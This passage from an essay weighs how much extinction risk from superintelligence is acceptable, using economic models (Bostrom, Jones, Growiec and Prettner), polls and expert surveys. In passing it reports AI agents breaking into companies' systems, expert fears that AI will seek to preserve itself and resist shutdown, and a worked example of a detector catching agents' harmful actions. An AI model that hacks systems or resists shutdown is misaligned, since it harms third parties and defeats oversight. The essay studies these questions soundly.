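Bostrom then adds discounting and diminishing returns to the model. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a life expectancy of 40 years counts as about 18 years and one of 1,400 as about 33, so most of the gain from a longer life disappears. People may also value extra years less when they already have many. Bostrom observes that few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying on the spot. He uses a curvature of 0.26, based on health economists' estimates of how quickly the value of extra years falls. This is much lower than Jones's γ because it describes years of life instead of money.

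However, life after superintelligence might be better as well as longer. Bostrom uses these changes mainly to study when to launch, but his formulas also give cutoffs for choosing between launching now and never launching.

| Assumptions | Risk cutoff |
|---|---|
| 1,400 years, each counting equally | 97% |
| 3% discount rate | 44% |
| 3% discount rate and diminishing returns | 35% |
| 3% discount rate, diminishing returns, and life twice as good | 61% |

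A planner who cares only about people alive today would still take large risks under all of these assumptions. But 35% is far below 97%, even though both rows use the same forecast of what AI could do.

### Waiting for a safer launch

People could also delay launching the system, instead of launching it now or never, while researchers make it safer, though some people would die in the meantime. Bostrom supposes that the risk of catastrophe falls by a fixed percentage each year until launch.

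Suppose the risk is 30% and falls by a tenth each year. Waiting a year cuts it by about 3 percentage points. During that year 2.5% of people die, and 70% of them would have survived a launch, so the delay costs about 1.75 points. Waiting is better. Once the risk is down to 10%, another year removes only 1 point and costs about 2.25, so it is time to launch. More exactly, the best moment comes when the risk has fallen to

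(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), m₁ is the rate afterwards (1/1,400) and r is the speed at which safety improves. A discount rate is added to the bottom of the fraction, which lowers the result. The table applies this to a system that starts with a 50% chance of killing everyone.

| Yearly fall in risk | Risk at launch | Wait | Risk at launch with 3% discounting | Wait with 3% discounting |
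|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | None | 37% | 29 years |
| 5% | 32% | 9 years | 23% | 15 years |
| 10% | 19% | 9 years | 15% | 11 years |
| 50% | 3% | 4 years | 3% | 4 years |

If safety hardly improves, waiting achieves little, and without discounting the planner launches at once despite the 50% risk. If safety improves very quickly, a short wait is enough. Long delays make sense at rates between these, when the danger is high and researchers are making steady but slow progress.

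Discounting makes the planner wait longer here because it shrinks the value of distant centuries. It can shorten the wait if life after launch would be far better than life now, since an impatient person wants the better life to start soon. Diminishing returns lengthen the wait, though not drastically at the curvature Bostrom uses.

He doubts that safety will improve at a constant rate. Until someone builds a superintelligent system, researchers can study only weaker ones. Once they have one, they can test it under controlled conditions and perhaps use it to help with their work, so he expects a burst of progress followed by diminishing returns. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is therefore to build the system quickly, then pause for months or a few years before fully deploying it. The length of the pause should depend on the results of safety tests, but this helps only if the people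 in charge are willing to delay after a bad result.

Bostrom warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. Development might move to military projects or less cooperative countries, or a temporary ban might become permanent. He says that, for reasons like these, his models do not by themselves support any particular policy.

### What the 97% leaves out

When Bostrom posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on LessWrong, he advised readers not to fixate on the specific numbers, and many of them objected instead to the assumptions behind those numbers.

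One reader pointed to a footnote in which Bostrom says the probability of doom could also stand for the expected share of people who die. On that reading, the simplest model treats a 97% chance of killing everyone the same as certainly killing 97% of people so that the remaining 3% can live for 1,400 years. The reader thought almost everyone would find the second option abhorrent, but added that anyone who cares even slightly about future generations would consider the first worse, because the surviving 3% could at least have descendants.

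Bostrom replied that it would be highly misleading to call a 97% risk "acceptable" based on this model. The figure is the risk below which launching raises life expectancy under the stated assumptions, and the simple model ignores diminishing returns and how benefits are distributed. He also thought there could be moral reasons to treat killing people at random differently from allowing technology to advance.

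His reply is right about what the 97% measures. But a weaker version of the reader's point still holds, because the later models also evaluate extinction risk by each person's chance of dying. In the table above, when safety improves by 5% a year, the planner launches with a 32% chance of extinction.

Other readers said that existing people want more than long and good lives for themselves. They also want their children to have good lives, and many want humanity to continue after them. Bostrom discusses concern for relatives, but only for those already alive. He suspects that old people's wish to protect their grandchildren roughly cancels out young people's wish to save their grandparents. One reader altered the model so that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. In the 5% case, they would then wait about 22 years instead of 9, and the risk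 at launch would fall from 32% to 16%.

Death may also not be the worst thing that a powerful AI system, or the people controlling it, could do to someone. A reader raised the possibility of many people living in permanent servitude. Bostrom's model gives failure a value of zero. If failure were as bad as a 1,400-year life is good, the condition would become (1 − x) × 1,400 − x × 1,400 > 40, and the cutoff would fall from 97% to about 49%.

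Another complaint was that Bostrom never estimates how likely medicine is to extend lives without superintelligence. He does, however, work out how longer lives would affect timing. If safety improved by 10% a year and there was no discounting, a planner would wait until the risk fell to 19% when people had 40 years left to live, but to about 4% if better treatments raised that to 200 years. The planner could wait longer because people would be less likely to die in the meantime.

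Häggström, who argued for democratic consent to AI risks, is harsher. In *Full speed ahead!*, he calls Bostrom's decision to consider only existing people a "deniability clause". He accuses Bostrom of including it so that he can retreat to a modest claim about one moral perspective whenever someone attacks the bolder conclusion that humanity should hurry. Häggström also doubts that the model captures what people want. He does not expect the average person to accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in order to live to 1,000.

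Bostrom told LessWrong readers that he would not defend the person-affecting view as the whole truth about ethics. He thinks its implications are worth working out because it might be part of a better theory. He has also written several papers from the impersonal view, which he considers even further from how governments behave, since they spend far more on present citizens than on people in distant centuries. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it gives a reason to act on the result only to people who also think that future people count for little, which many of his critics do not.

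### A planner who accepts almost no risk

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach much stricter conclusions. They too model a planner who wants the best for humanity and assume that AI brings very fast growth, 30% a year against 1.75% without it. With their preferred discount rate of 3% and γ of 1.5, the planner would accept a one-time extinction risk of at most 0.28%. Raising γ to 2 reduces this limit to about 0.001%, and lowering γ to 1 raises it to 45%.

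Jones's cutoff for a γ of 2 was 4.9%, more than 4,000 times higher than Growiec and Prettner's, even though he assumes slower growth. The main reason is that the two models put different values on a year of life. Jones chose his numbers so that v(c) would match the 6 years of consumption he derives from estimates of the value of life. Growiec and Prettner set the value of life to zero at the lowest consumption a person can survive on and let it rise from there. Their published cutoffs imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. With a γ of 1.5, this puts people extremely close to the ceiling, so AI can add almost nothing, and v(c) is about 430.

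For someone who consumes $40,000 a year, a v(c) of 430 would make a year of life worth about $17 million, compared with Jones's $250,000. Setting v(c) to 6, with everything else unchanged, raises the cutoff from 0.28% to about 16%. The 0.28% cutoff is therefore hard to defend as a description of how people trade money against danger to themselves.

Growiec and Prettner point out that a society can recover from individual deaths by having children but cannot recover from extinction, so humanity may have reason to be more cautious about its survival than people are about their own lives. They also concede that applying ordinary measures of risk aversion to the survival of the species is "uncharted territory".

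They consider dangers that Jones's one-time gamble leaves out. An AI system might serve people well at first and turn against them decades later, or its side effects might accumulate as the economy grows. In their preferred case, the planner would accept an AI that was certain to end humanity, as long as extinction came at least 196 years after the AI took over. At a 3% discount rate, everything after those 196 years makes up only 0.28% of the value of the future, so the planner regards certain extinction two centuries from now as no worse than a 0.28% chance of extinction today. Anyone who thinks it is much worse has to reject the discount rate, whatever they think of AI.

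Growiec and Prettner also ask how much consumption a planner would give up to make AI safe if nobody could stop its development. A planner with a γ of 1, who would accept a 45% risk, would still give up 87.5% of consumption every year to eliminate a 10% chance of immediate extinction. So planners who disagree about whether to launch a dangerous system could still agree to fund the safety research that supporters of the shared-harm view favour.

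### What future people add to the stakes

The difference between person-affecting and impersonal views is easiest to see in a choice about delay. Suppose people can launch superintelligence now, with some risk of extinction, or wait 100 years and launch it with no risk.

Waiting for a safe launch is disastrous on a person-affecting view, because at Bostrom's death rates only 8% of the people alive today would live to see it. Average life expectancy among everyone now alive would be about 152 years with waiting, compared with 1,400 if an immediate launch succeeded, so launching now is better for them at any risk of failure below 89%.

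On an impersonal view, a 100-year delay is short compared with humanity's possible future. Suppose humanity could last another 800,000 years, as in the earlier example of a typical species, with a constant population and every year counting equally. Even if the century of waiting were worth nothing, only 100/800,000 of the future's value would be lost. The highest risk worth taking to avoid the delay is therefore 0.0125%, about 7,000 times lower than on the person-affecting view. The two planners reach these different limits even though they accept the same forecasts and both think extinction would be terrible.

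In 2023, Hendrycks and co-authors gave an even stricter benchmark of 0.001% per century. This is 50 times lower than Ord's upper limit for natural threats, but it isn't directly comparable to the risk of a single launch because it is a continuing rate.

An impersonal view sometimes calls for less caution. In Jones's model, the planner counts people not yet born, and a lower discount rate gives them more weight. If AI brings infinite consumption but does not reduce mortality, the lower rate reduces the cutoff from 7.1% to 3.1% for a γ of 2. If AI also halves mortality, the same change raises the cutoff from 30% to 91%, because every later generation would live longer.

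Jones explains this by imagining a world where the same number of people are born every year. Doubling the length of their lives doubles the number alive at any time. A planner who adds up everyone's welfare without discounting would accept a 50% risk of extinction to double lifespans.

The planner in that example chooses between AI now and no AI ever, so if the planner refuses the gamble, all future generations lose the extra years. If people could have the same benefits a century later at less risk, most of those generations would lose nothing by the delay. How much risk is acceptable on an impersonal view therefore depends heavily on whether there will ever be a safer way to get the same benefits.

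### Facts, values and the numbers in between

Evidence could settle some of the inputs to these models, but others are value-laden.

| Input | What would settle it |
|---|---|
| How much growth and extra life AI would bring | Evidence |
| How likely a catastrophe is, and how fast safety improves | Evidence |
| How people trade money against risks to their own lives | Evidence about their choices |
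| Whether to use those choices in deciding for humanity | Values |
| How much to discount the welfare of later generations | Values |
| Whether possible future people count | Values |
| Whether extinction is worse than the same number of separate deaths | Values |

Choosing values of γ and v(c) for a decision about extinction involves a moral judgement, even though the values look like facts. Researchers can measure how much extra pay a construction worker wants for a dangerous job. But the worker is risking his own life for a wage he will receive, and he usually expects the rest of the world to carry on if he dies. Anyone who applies that measurement to extinction is judging that the two risks deserve the same treatment.

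Better evidence about the danger would end the disagreement only if it showed that the risk was above or below everyone's cutoff. Otherwise, two people could agree on every prediction and still disagree about whether to accept the risk.

### One planner, equal shares

Jones's condition does not depend on population size because he gives everyone the same consumption, the same growth and the same chance of dying. Adding more people then multiplies the gain and the loss by the same number. Treating everyone the same simplifies the mathematics, but it also removes any question of who benefits.

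Suppose instead that AI raised consumption by 18% a year for half the population and by 2% for the other half, so the average was still 10%. With an annual risk of 1%, the ratio of growth to risk, g/δ, would be 18 for the first half and 2 for the second. Since a year of life is worth 6 years of consumption to both halves, the first would want to run the AI and the second would want to switch it off. A planner who looked only at the average would run it, because the average ratio of 10 is above 6.

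Bostrom's simplest model assumes that everyone gets the full 1,400 years, which a LessWrong reader doubted. If only one person in ten received the treatment and the others still had 40 years, average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 0.1 × 1,400 + 0.9 × 40, or 176 years. Launching would then raise the average at any risk below 77%, but nine in ten people would face that risk without gaining any years.

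## Which people would accept more risk, and what surveys show

The economists' planner makes one decision for everybody, but the same formulas can be applied to each person separately. The risk cutoffs are then higher for poor, old and sick people than for rich, young and healthy ones. Polls suggest that real people's willingness to accept risk does not follow this pattern.

### Income and the value of a year of life

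In Jones's simple model, running a dangerous AI for another year is worthwhile as long as growth, g, exceeds the annual chance of extinction multiplied by v(c), the value of a year of life. One person's annual risk cutoff is therefore g/v(c). When γ is 2, Jones has

v(c) = 7c − 1

where c is the person's consumption as a multiple of the US average, about $40,000. The table shows what this means for three people if AI raises everyone's consumption by 10% a year.

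| Yearly consumption | Gain from 10% growth | Value of a year of life | Highest acceptable annual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $2,000 | $50,000 | 4% |
| $40,000 | $4,000 | $240,000 | 1.7% |
| $80,000 | $8,000 | $1,040,000 | 0.8% |

The richest person gains four times as many dollars as the poorest but has about 21 times as much to lose. At an annual risk of 1%, the richest would switch the AI off and the other two would keep it running. At 2%, only the poorest would keep it running.

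How much rich and poor people disagree depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra money loses value as a person gets richer. If γ is 1, the cutoffs for the poorest and richest people in the table are 1.9% and 1.5%, so they barely disagree. If γ is 3, the cutoffs are 8.9% and 0.4%.

Jones expects people in the poorest countries, like poor people in the United States, to be more willing to gamble with their lives for a much higher standard of living. This is plausible, but his formula can't be used to estimate how much more willing they would be. He puts living standards in the least developed countries at about a fiftieth of American ones, or $800 a year. At that level, 7c − 1 is negative, which absurdly implies that life is worse than death. Jones notes that v(c) should probably not fall below 1, but the formula gives a value below 1 for anyone who consumes less than about $11,400. With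 a floor of 1, nobody would accept an annual risk above 10% in return for 10% growth.

There is also a moral reason to be careful with these numbers. The person on $20,000 accepts a 4% risk because she badly needs the $2,000. If someone gave her another $20,000 a year, her cutoff would fall to 1.7%. A company that cited poor people's willingness to accept risk would be relying on a need that money could relieve without endangering anyone.

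### Age, health and the cost of waiting

Bostrom's simplest rule divides the years a person has left by the years she would have if superintelligence succeeded, then subtracts the result from 1 to get her cutoff for acceptable risk. Someone with 5 years left who would gain 20 more has a cutoff of 1 − 5/25, or 80%. For someone with 60 years left, the same gain gives a cutoff of 1 − 60/80, or 25%.

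| Years left without AI | Gain of 20 years | Life of 1,400 years | Life of 1,400 years, 3% discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80% | 99.6% | 87% |
| 40 | 33% | 97% | 44% |
| 60 | 25% | 95.7% | 34% |

The conflict between old and young over how much risk to accept nearly disappears if the possible gain is 1,400 years of life, because even the 60 years a young person might lose are few by comparison. The conflict returns if later years are discounted, because the young person's next few decades then count for more relative to the years after them.

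Health affects the cutoff because a serious illness leaves a person fewer years and may make those years worse. Suppose two people each have 40 years left and would gain 20 more in full health. The healthy person's cutoff is 33%. If illness makes the other person's life half as good as it would be after a cure, her cutoff is 1 − (0.5 × 40)/60, or 67%.

These cutoffs assume a choice between launching now and never launching. People disagree more sharply when they can also wait. Suppose superintelligence would bring 1,400 years of life, the risk of catastrophe starts at 50%, and safety research cuts that risk by a tenth each year. Under Bostrom's timing rule without discounting, someone who expects to live 5 more years should launch at any risk below 65%, and so should launch now. Someone who expects to live 60 more years should wait until the risk falls to 13%, which takes almost 13 years.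 By then the first person has only an 8% chance of being alive. No launch date suits them both, even though each would accept a risk above 95% if the only alternative were never launching.

### Why concern for the worst-off can favour speed

Bostrom concludes that people who are "old, sick, poor, downtrodden, miserable" should, other things equal, want an earlier launch than people who are comfortable. The worse-off have less to lose and more to gain, and many of them cannot wait for a safer launch. A prioritarian, who gives extra weight to the worse-off, would therefore launch sooner than someone who weighs everyone equally.

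Bostrom reports that people in poor countries have fewer years left to live on average, even though their populations are younger. Life expectancy at birth differs by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries. The gap is considerably smaller for the average years people have left, given their current ages.

The argument is less secure for the old, because it depends on what makes someone badly off. If having few years left is a misfortune, old people deserve extra weight, which strengthens the case for speed. But if having already lived a long time counts as good fortune, the young deserve the extra weight, which favours waiting. Bostrom rejects this second view by imagining a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 unless they get a treatment that would let them live to 50. There is only one dose, and he finds it implausible that the 10-year-old has a stronger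 claim to it merely for having lived less so far.

Bostrom considers another view, on which a life is complete at about seventy, so dying earlier is bad but living much longer adds little. This would make the benefits of AI smaller and favour much longer delays, since the young still have years to gain before that point and the old do not. Bostrom thinks people find the view attractive because old age now brings pain and loneliness, which successful AI might cure. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health, so they evidently still wanted the time.

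Bostrom does not claim that old and poor people will actually ask for a faster launch. They may have different beliefs about the danger, misjudge their own interests, or care about other people. A grandmother might accept a later launch for her grandchild's sake. He also leaves out unequal profits, such as extra gains for the leading country or the people who build the system.

### If the gains never reach the poor

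That last exclusion matters because the poor person's higher cutoff depends on her getting the benefits. Suppose the AI raises the consumption of the person on $20,000 by only 2% a year. Her cutoff is then 2%/2.5, or 0.8%, about the same as that of the person on $80,000 who gets the full 10%. At an annual risk of 1%, she would switch the AI off, while someone on an average income would keep it running.

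The same is true of medicine. A person with 30 years left who is sure of gaining 20 more has a cutoff of 40%. If she has only a one-in-ten chance of receiving the treatment, her expected gain is two years and her cutoff is 1 − 30/32, or 6%. If the treatment would give her a 1,400-year life, her cutoff is 82% even with the same one-in-ten chance, so a large enough gain can make up for poor access. If she has no chance of receiving the treatment, she should refuse any risk.

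If the worse-off face the danger and get little in return, giving them extra weight is a reason to stop or slow down. Whether prioritarians should hurry therefore depends on who will own the systems and who will pay for the treatments.

### Who wants limits on superintelligence?

The most detailed recent American evidence is Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a poll of 2,000 US adults conducted between 29 September and 5 October 2025. The pollsters told respondents that superhuman AI means systems that far exceed the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, and that supporters expect enormous benefits while critics warn of extreme risks. They then asked how respondents wanted it developed.

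According to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, 30% of respondents said that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, and 34% said that developers should wait for confirmation that people can control it and make it safe. Another 16% wanted development through normal business processes or as quickly as possible, and 16% fell in between. For AI that only matches human experts, 56% gave one of the two most cautious answers, compared with 64% for superhuman AI.

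The cautious group resembled adults overall in their politics, but 45% were 55 or older and 55% were women. The enthusiasts were 66% male, 39% were under 35, 22% worked in technology and 47% were Republicans. Even so, Democrats and Republicans both ranked slow, heavily regulated development first among the approaches offered. A University of Wisconsin–Madison survey of 2,519 US adults (2026) also found that AI was not a polarised issue, though the parties differed in how much they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind.

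The age pattern is the opposite of what Bostrom's rule predicts, since older people have fewer years to lose and should be more willing to gamble. The income pattern also goes against the rule, though less clearly. In households earning less than $50,000, an immediate pause until developers prove safety was the second most popular approach. It was not among the top three in households earning more than $100,000, where "regulation like software" came first.

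Those rankings don't show how large the income gap was, and other differences between the groups could explain it. Older people were also overrepresented among those who knew most about what AI can already do. Of those who knew most, 72% gave a cautious answer on superhuman AI, compared with 49% of those who knew least. People who called themselves experts or used AI every day were more open to development than those who scored well on the knowledge questions.

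The models and the poll may diverge partly because many people do not want the benefits the models assume. Bostrom's high cutoffs come entirely from ending disease, ageing and death, but only 58% of respondents called that a good reason to develop superhuman AI, and 22% called it a bad one. Curing diseases with expert-level AI was more popular, at 83%.

Many respondents also worried about who would benefit. For expert-level AI, 63% thought a massive concentration of wealth and power was a good reason not to develop it, and 64% said the same of AI systems pursuing their goals in harmful ways. For superhuman AI, the figures were 65% for concentration of power and 66% each for systems becoming impossible to control and for possible human extinction. Concerns about who benefits and about loss of control therefore got about equal support from Americans. Respondents could object to every item on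 the list, so these figures don't show how they would rank the two concerns if they had to choose.

A campaign can easily overstate the results of a poll like this one. In the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the institute's president, Max Tegmark, said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". Only 5% supported fast, unregulated development, but the other 95% appear to include undecided people and some who would let companies proceed in the normal way. The 64% is a fairer measure of support for strict limits.

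Australians seem similarly wary, although pollsters there asked different questions. *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026), by the campaign group Safe AI Campaign, reports that almost two-thirds thought AI was moving too fast and 46% thought its risks outweighed its benefits. Their main worries were jobs, privacy and criminal misuse, and someone could want AI to slow down for those reasons without having thought about AI takeover.

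### What chance of catastrophe would people accept?

Most polls measure whether people are worried or want regulation, which reveals little about how much risk they would accept. A survey of 933 Australians comes much closer to measuring this. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports that half of respondents would not accept even a 1% catastrophic risk in exchange for solving climate change and extending lifespans by 20 years.

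A 20-year gain is the smaller prize in Bostrom's example, where someone with 40 years left would accept a risk of up to 33%. Discounting at 3% a year lowers this to about 15%, which is still far above the risk that half the Australians refused, even though they were also offered a solution to climate change. Häggström had guessed that the average person would turn down a 1% risk even for the chance to live to 1,000. The Australians were offered far fewer extra years, but their answers were much closer to his guess than to the result of Bostrom's formula.

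Several things could explain the gap. People may think a risk of everyone dying together is worse than the same risk to themselves alone. They may care about children and future generations. Some may reject any gamble described as "catastrophic", whatever the probability, in which case their answer reflects a general attitude rather than a precise cutoff.

Still, half of the respondents did not refuse. The question gave everyone the same probability and benefits, so if people took it at face value, their answers differed because of their values. This is about the most direct polling evidence for the distributive-risk view. Noetel's article does not break the answers down by age, income or health, so it can't show whether the people who would gamble are the ones the models predict would.

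Australians were also willing to wait for advanced AI. Eighty percent supported a 10-year delay to cut the catastrophic risk from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority supported even 50-year delays. By Bostrom's simplest rule, the 10-year delay would be a mistake if AI brought 1,400-year lives. Someone with 40 years left could expect 0.95 × 1,400, or 1,330 years, from an immediate launch, but only about 1,094 with the delay, mainly because she has a 22% chance of dying while she waits. But as Noetel describes it, the delay question included nothing about longer lives. Someone who expects AI to bring only better software and cheaper services loses little by waiting ten years.

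Noetel puts more emphasis on another result, that 94% expect AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, where the risk of death is about one in 30 million per flight. He compares this with forecasters' estimates of AI catastrophe, between 2% and 12% by 2100. The result is striking as evidence of what people expect, but it is a weaker measure of acceptable risk than the gamble, because nobody had to give up anything to choose the highest standard. The same people might accept a lower standard if they knew what they would have to give up for aviation-level safety.

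Trust also affects survey answers. Only 23% of Australians trusted technology companies to ensure that AI was safe. A person who is told of a 1% risk by a company she distrusts may assume the risk is 10%, and she may also discount the promised benefits.

### Agreeing on a sentence

Public statements show that many people think AI could be catastrophic. Hundreds of researchers and industry leaders signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of May 2023, which urged the world to treat the danger of AI causing human extinction as a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

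Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, collect several surveys that asked people whether they agreed with the same statement. In July 2023, 70% of 1,001 US voters agreed. In 2024, only about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates did. The undergraduates are mostly young and have many years to lose, so if worry depended on life expectancy alone, they would be more worried than the voters.

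The October 2025 statement goes further, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done "safely and controllably" and until there is "strong public buy-in". Nolan (2025), in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’ call on AI*, describes the signatories as AI scientists, celebrities, policymakers and faith leaders. Transformer reports that they also include five Nobel laureates and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Transformer's publisher receives money from the Future of Life Institute, which organised the statement.

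Prince Harry and Steve Bannon presumably disagree about most of politics, so their signatures are good evidence for the shared-harm view, but weaker evidence of agreement about how much risk is acceptable. The 2023 sentence sets no limit on risk, so the heads of companies that were building advanced AI could sign it and keep building. The 2025 statement does set conditions, and the second requires consent. A signatory who cared only about safety would not need that condition, because the first would already cover the danger.

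### Different estimates or different values?

When two people disagree about pausing AI, they may disagree about how dangerous it is, about how much danger is acceptable, or both. Researchers cannot determine which from a poll that covers only the pause.

| | Estimated chance of catastrophe | Highest chance she would accept | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 20% | 10% | Pause |
| Beth | 2% | 1% | Pause |
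| Chloe | 2% | 10% | Go ahead |

Ana and Beth give the pollster the same answer, but if new research convinced everyone that the risk was 2%, only Ana would change her mind. Evidence could settle Ana's disagreement with Chloe, but not Beth's, because Beth and Chloe already agree on the evidence.

Experts' estimates of the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe vary enormously. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts it at 99%, with Yann LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero. That gap is enough to explain why the two disagree about policy, even if they share the same values.

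Field surveyed 111 people with research or professional experience in AI and found two clusters of beliefs. One group saw AI as a controllable tool, thought catastrophic risks were overstated and wanted artificial general intelligence (AGI) sooner. The other saw future AI as an uncontrollable agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself. Respondents rated the claim that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Those who wanted AGI soon gave it 3.4 on average, and those who never wanted it gave it 1.8.

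This suggests that much of the dispute among experts is factual, but it doesn't prove it, because someone who wants the technology for other reasons may find it convenient to believe it can be switched off. The sample is also small, with a response rate of about 10%, and most of its safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme. Still, 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and they must include some of the relaxed group.

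The decisions of AI company heads are harder to explain by their risk estimates. Growiec and Prettner report that Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have mentioned chances of catastrophe of around 10–25% while continuing to develop AI. In March 2026, forecasters on the prediction platform Metaculus gave an average 5% chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 from all causes, with AI responsible for about 3 percentage points of that. So these executives see more danger than the forecasters do. They may accept more risk than other people, or expect to gain more. They may also believe that rivals would build the same systems if they stopped, so stopping would not make anyone safer. Whether that last belief is true does not depend on how much risk a person would accept.

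Stated probabilities can also change quickly. Kestin and Soares surveyed 89 people before and after an event at Harvard in March 2026, where Soares summarised the case that advanced AI threatens extinction and Kestin raised counterarguments. In about an hour, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment rose from around 50% to around 70%. Agreement that the risk should be a global priority rose only from 93% to 96%, partly because it started near 100%. Of the 15 people who had previously heard little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Among ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them.

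These people had chosen to attend a talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Soares co-wrote, so their estimates are not evidence of what the public thinks. But if one evening can shift an estimate by 20 percentage points, a poll of such estimates is not measuring settled beliefs.

### Who is exposed and who is responsible

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked experts about vulnerability as well as danger. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and may then revise their answers. In three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries rated 24 kinds of AI risk over the next five years.

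On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if organisations and governments took no extra precautions. With pragmatic, cost-effective precautions, the estimate fell from 21.5% to 12% for AI with dangerous capabilities and from about 17% to 9% for misalignment. "Catastrophe" here covers much more than takeover, since more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses would qualify. These figures are therefore not comparable with the extinction cutoffs in the economic models.

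On a five-point scale, the experts gave AI users and other affected members of the public median vulnerability scores of 4 or 5 for nearly all the risks. Developers of general-purpose AI typically scored 3 or 4, and companies that supply computing power and data mostly scored 2. But the experts held developers, governments and regulators most responsible for addressing the risks, and the affected public much less so.

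Saeri and colleagues describe this as a problem of incentives, because a developer who slows down bears the burden while the public gets most of the safety. Their finding supports the distributive-risk view for AI risks in general, but it is less decisive for a takeover that kills everyone, where developers would be as vulnerable as anybody else. Even then, developers would have had the profits and the power to decide beforehand.

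Saeri and colleagues regard the experts' disagreements about who is vulnerable as largely empirical, so better data could in principle resolve them. They regard disagreements about responsibility as largely normative, such as whether a company that rents out computers should answer for what its customers' AI systems do. They did not ask the experts what chance of catastrophe they would accept. They say a 10% chance over five years would be intolerable under many risk-governance frameworks, but that standard comes from other industries, and someone has to decide to apply it to AI.

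Participants rated only risks they had relevant knowledge of, except when naming their top concerns. Of the participants, 79% came from Europe or North America. Saeri and colleagues warn that people who volunteer for such studies may be unusually worried, and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than successful forecasters do. Noetel, who reported the Australian survey, is also this study's corresponding author, so the two research teams overlap.

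### What polls cannot establish

A survey question can suggest a danger that respondents had not considered. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in a survey of AI researchers because he thought many of its questions took the existential-risk perspective for granted. Vague wording can also make answers hard to interpret. In Roy Morgan's *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025), 25% said AI presents a risk of human extinction within twenty years, up from 20% in 2023. Respondents could say yes whether they thought the chance was one in a thousand or one in two.

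Even a well-worded poll would fall short of informed consent. Someone who consents to surgery learns what the operation involves, can ask questions, and can stop it by saying no. Bryson Gillette's respondents read a short description of superhuman AI and had no power to stop it. Fewer than half could correctly say whether current AI can deceive people, and even fewer could say whether it can act to avoid being shut down. The American and Australian surveys came before OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems in mid-2026, and those break-ins may have changed some minds.

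Majority support for a delay doesn't mean the minority accepts it either. If AI is delayed ten years because 80% of Australians would wait that long for safer AI, a dying person among the other 20% may lose her only chance of a cure.

The surveys mostly leave out the people about whom the models make their boldest predictions. Jones expects the people most willing to accept risk to live in the poorest countries, but the detailed polls here come from the United States and Australia. A farmer on $800 a year might accept more risk than any of these respondents, or might refuse because she expects the gains to go to Americans. Surveys of adults also exclude children, who have the most years to lose, and cannot include people not yet born.

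## Where choices about burdens enter safety research and release decisions

People disagree about how much AI risk to take, but one could argue that researchers can stay out of the dispute. Voters and company heads would decide who bears the risk, while engineers would build tools that make loss of control less likely. Looking at a single tool is the easiest way to see whether the work can be divided like this.

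### A detector with two settings

Suppose a company's AI agents carry out a million tasks a day for customers, and in 100 of them the agent does something harmful, such as breaking into a stranger's server. A detector stops any task that looks suspicious. The company can run the detector at either of two settings.

| Setting | Harmful actions caught | Harmful actions missed | Harmless tasks stopped |
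|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 90 | 10 | 10,000 |
| Lenient | 60 | 40 | 1,000 |

Because harmful actions are so rare, only about 6% of the tasks the detector stops at the lenient setting are harmful, and fewer than 1% at the strict setting.

Moving from the lenient setting to the strict one prevents 30 more harmful actions but stops 9,000 more harmless tasks, or 300 for each harmful action prevented. The strict setting is therefore better for anyone who thinks one harmful action is worse than 300 interruptions. If each interruption delays a user by ten minutes, 300 of them add up to 50 hours. That is a very small delay if it stops an agent from shutting down a hospital's computers, but a long one if it only keeps the agent off a public web page it was told to avoid.

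False alarms harm users, while misses harm third parties such as the server's owner, who may never have heard of the company. Suppose each false alarm costs the company $2 in refunds. Each missed action costs its victim $3,000, but the company pays only $100 of that on average, because most victims never find out whose agent was responsible. The lenient setting then costs the company $6,000 a day and the strict one $21,000, so the company has a reason to choose the lenient one. With the victims' full losses included, the lenient setting costs $122,000 a day and the strict one $50,000. Engineers can measure how many actions each setting catches, but the company still has to decide whose losses to count.

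False alarms can also fall unevenly on users. Security researchers do legitimate work that looks like hacking. If they account for 5% of the tasks but half of the false alarms, the strict setting stops 10% of their harmless tasks and about 0.5% of everyone else's. People objected to the same kind of gap in false positive rates in COMPAS.

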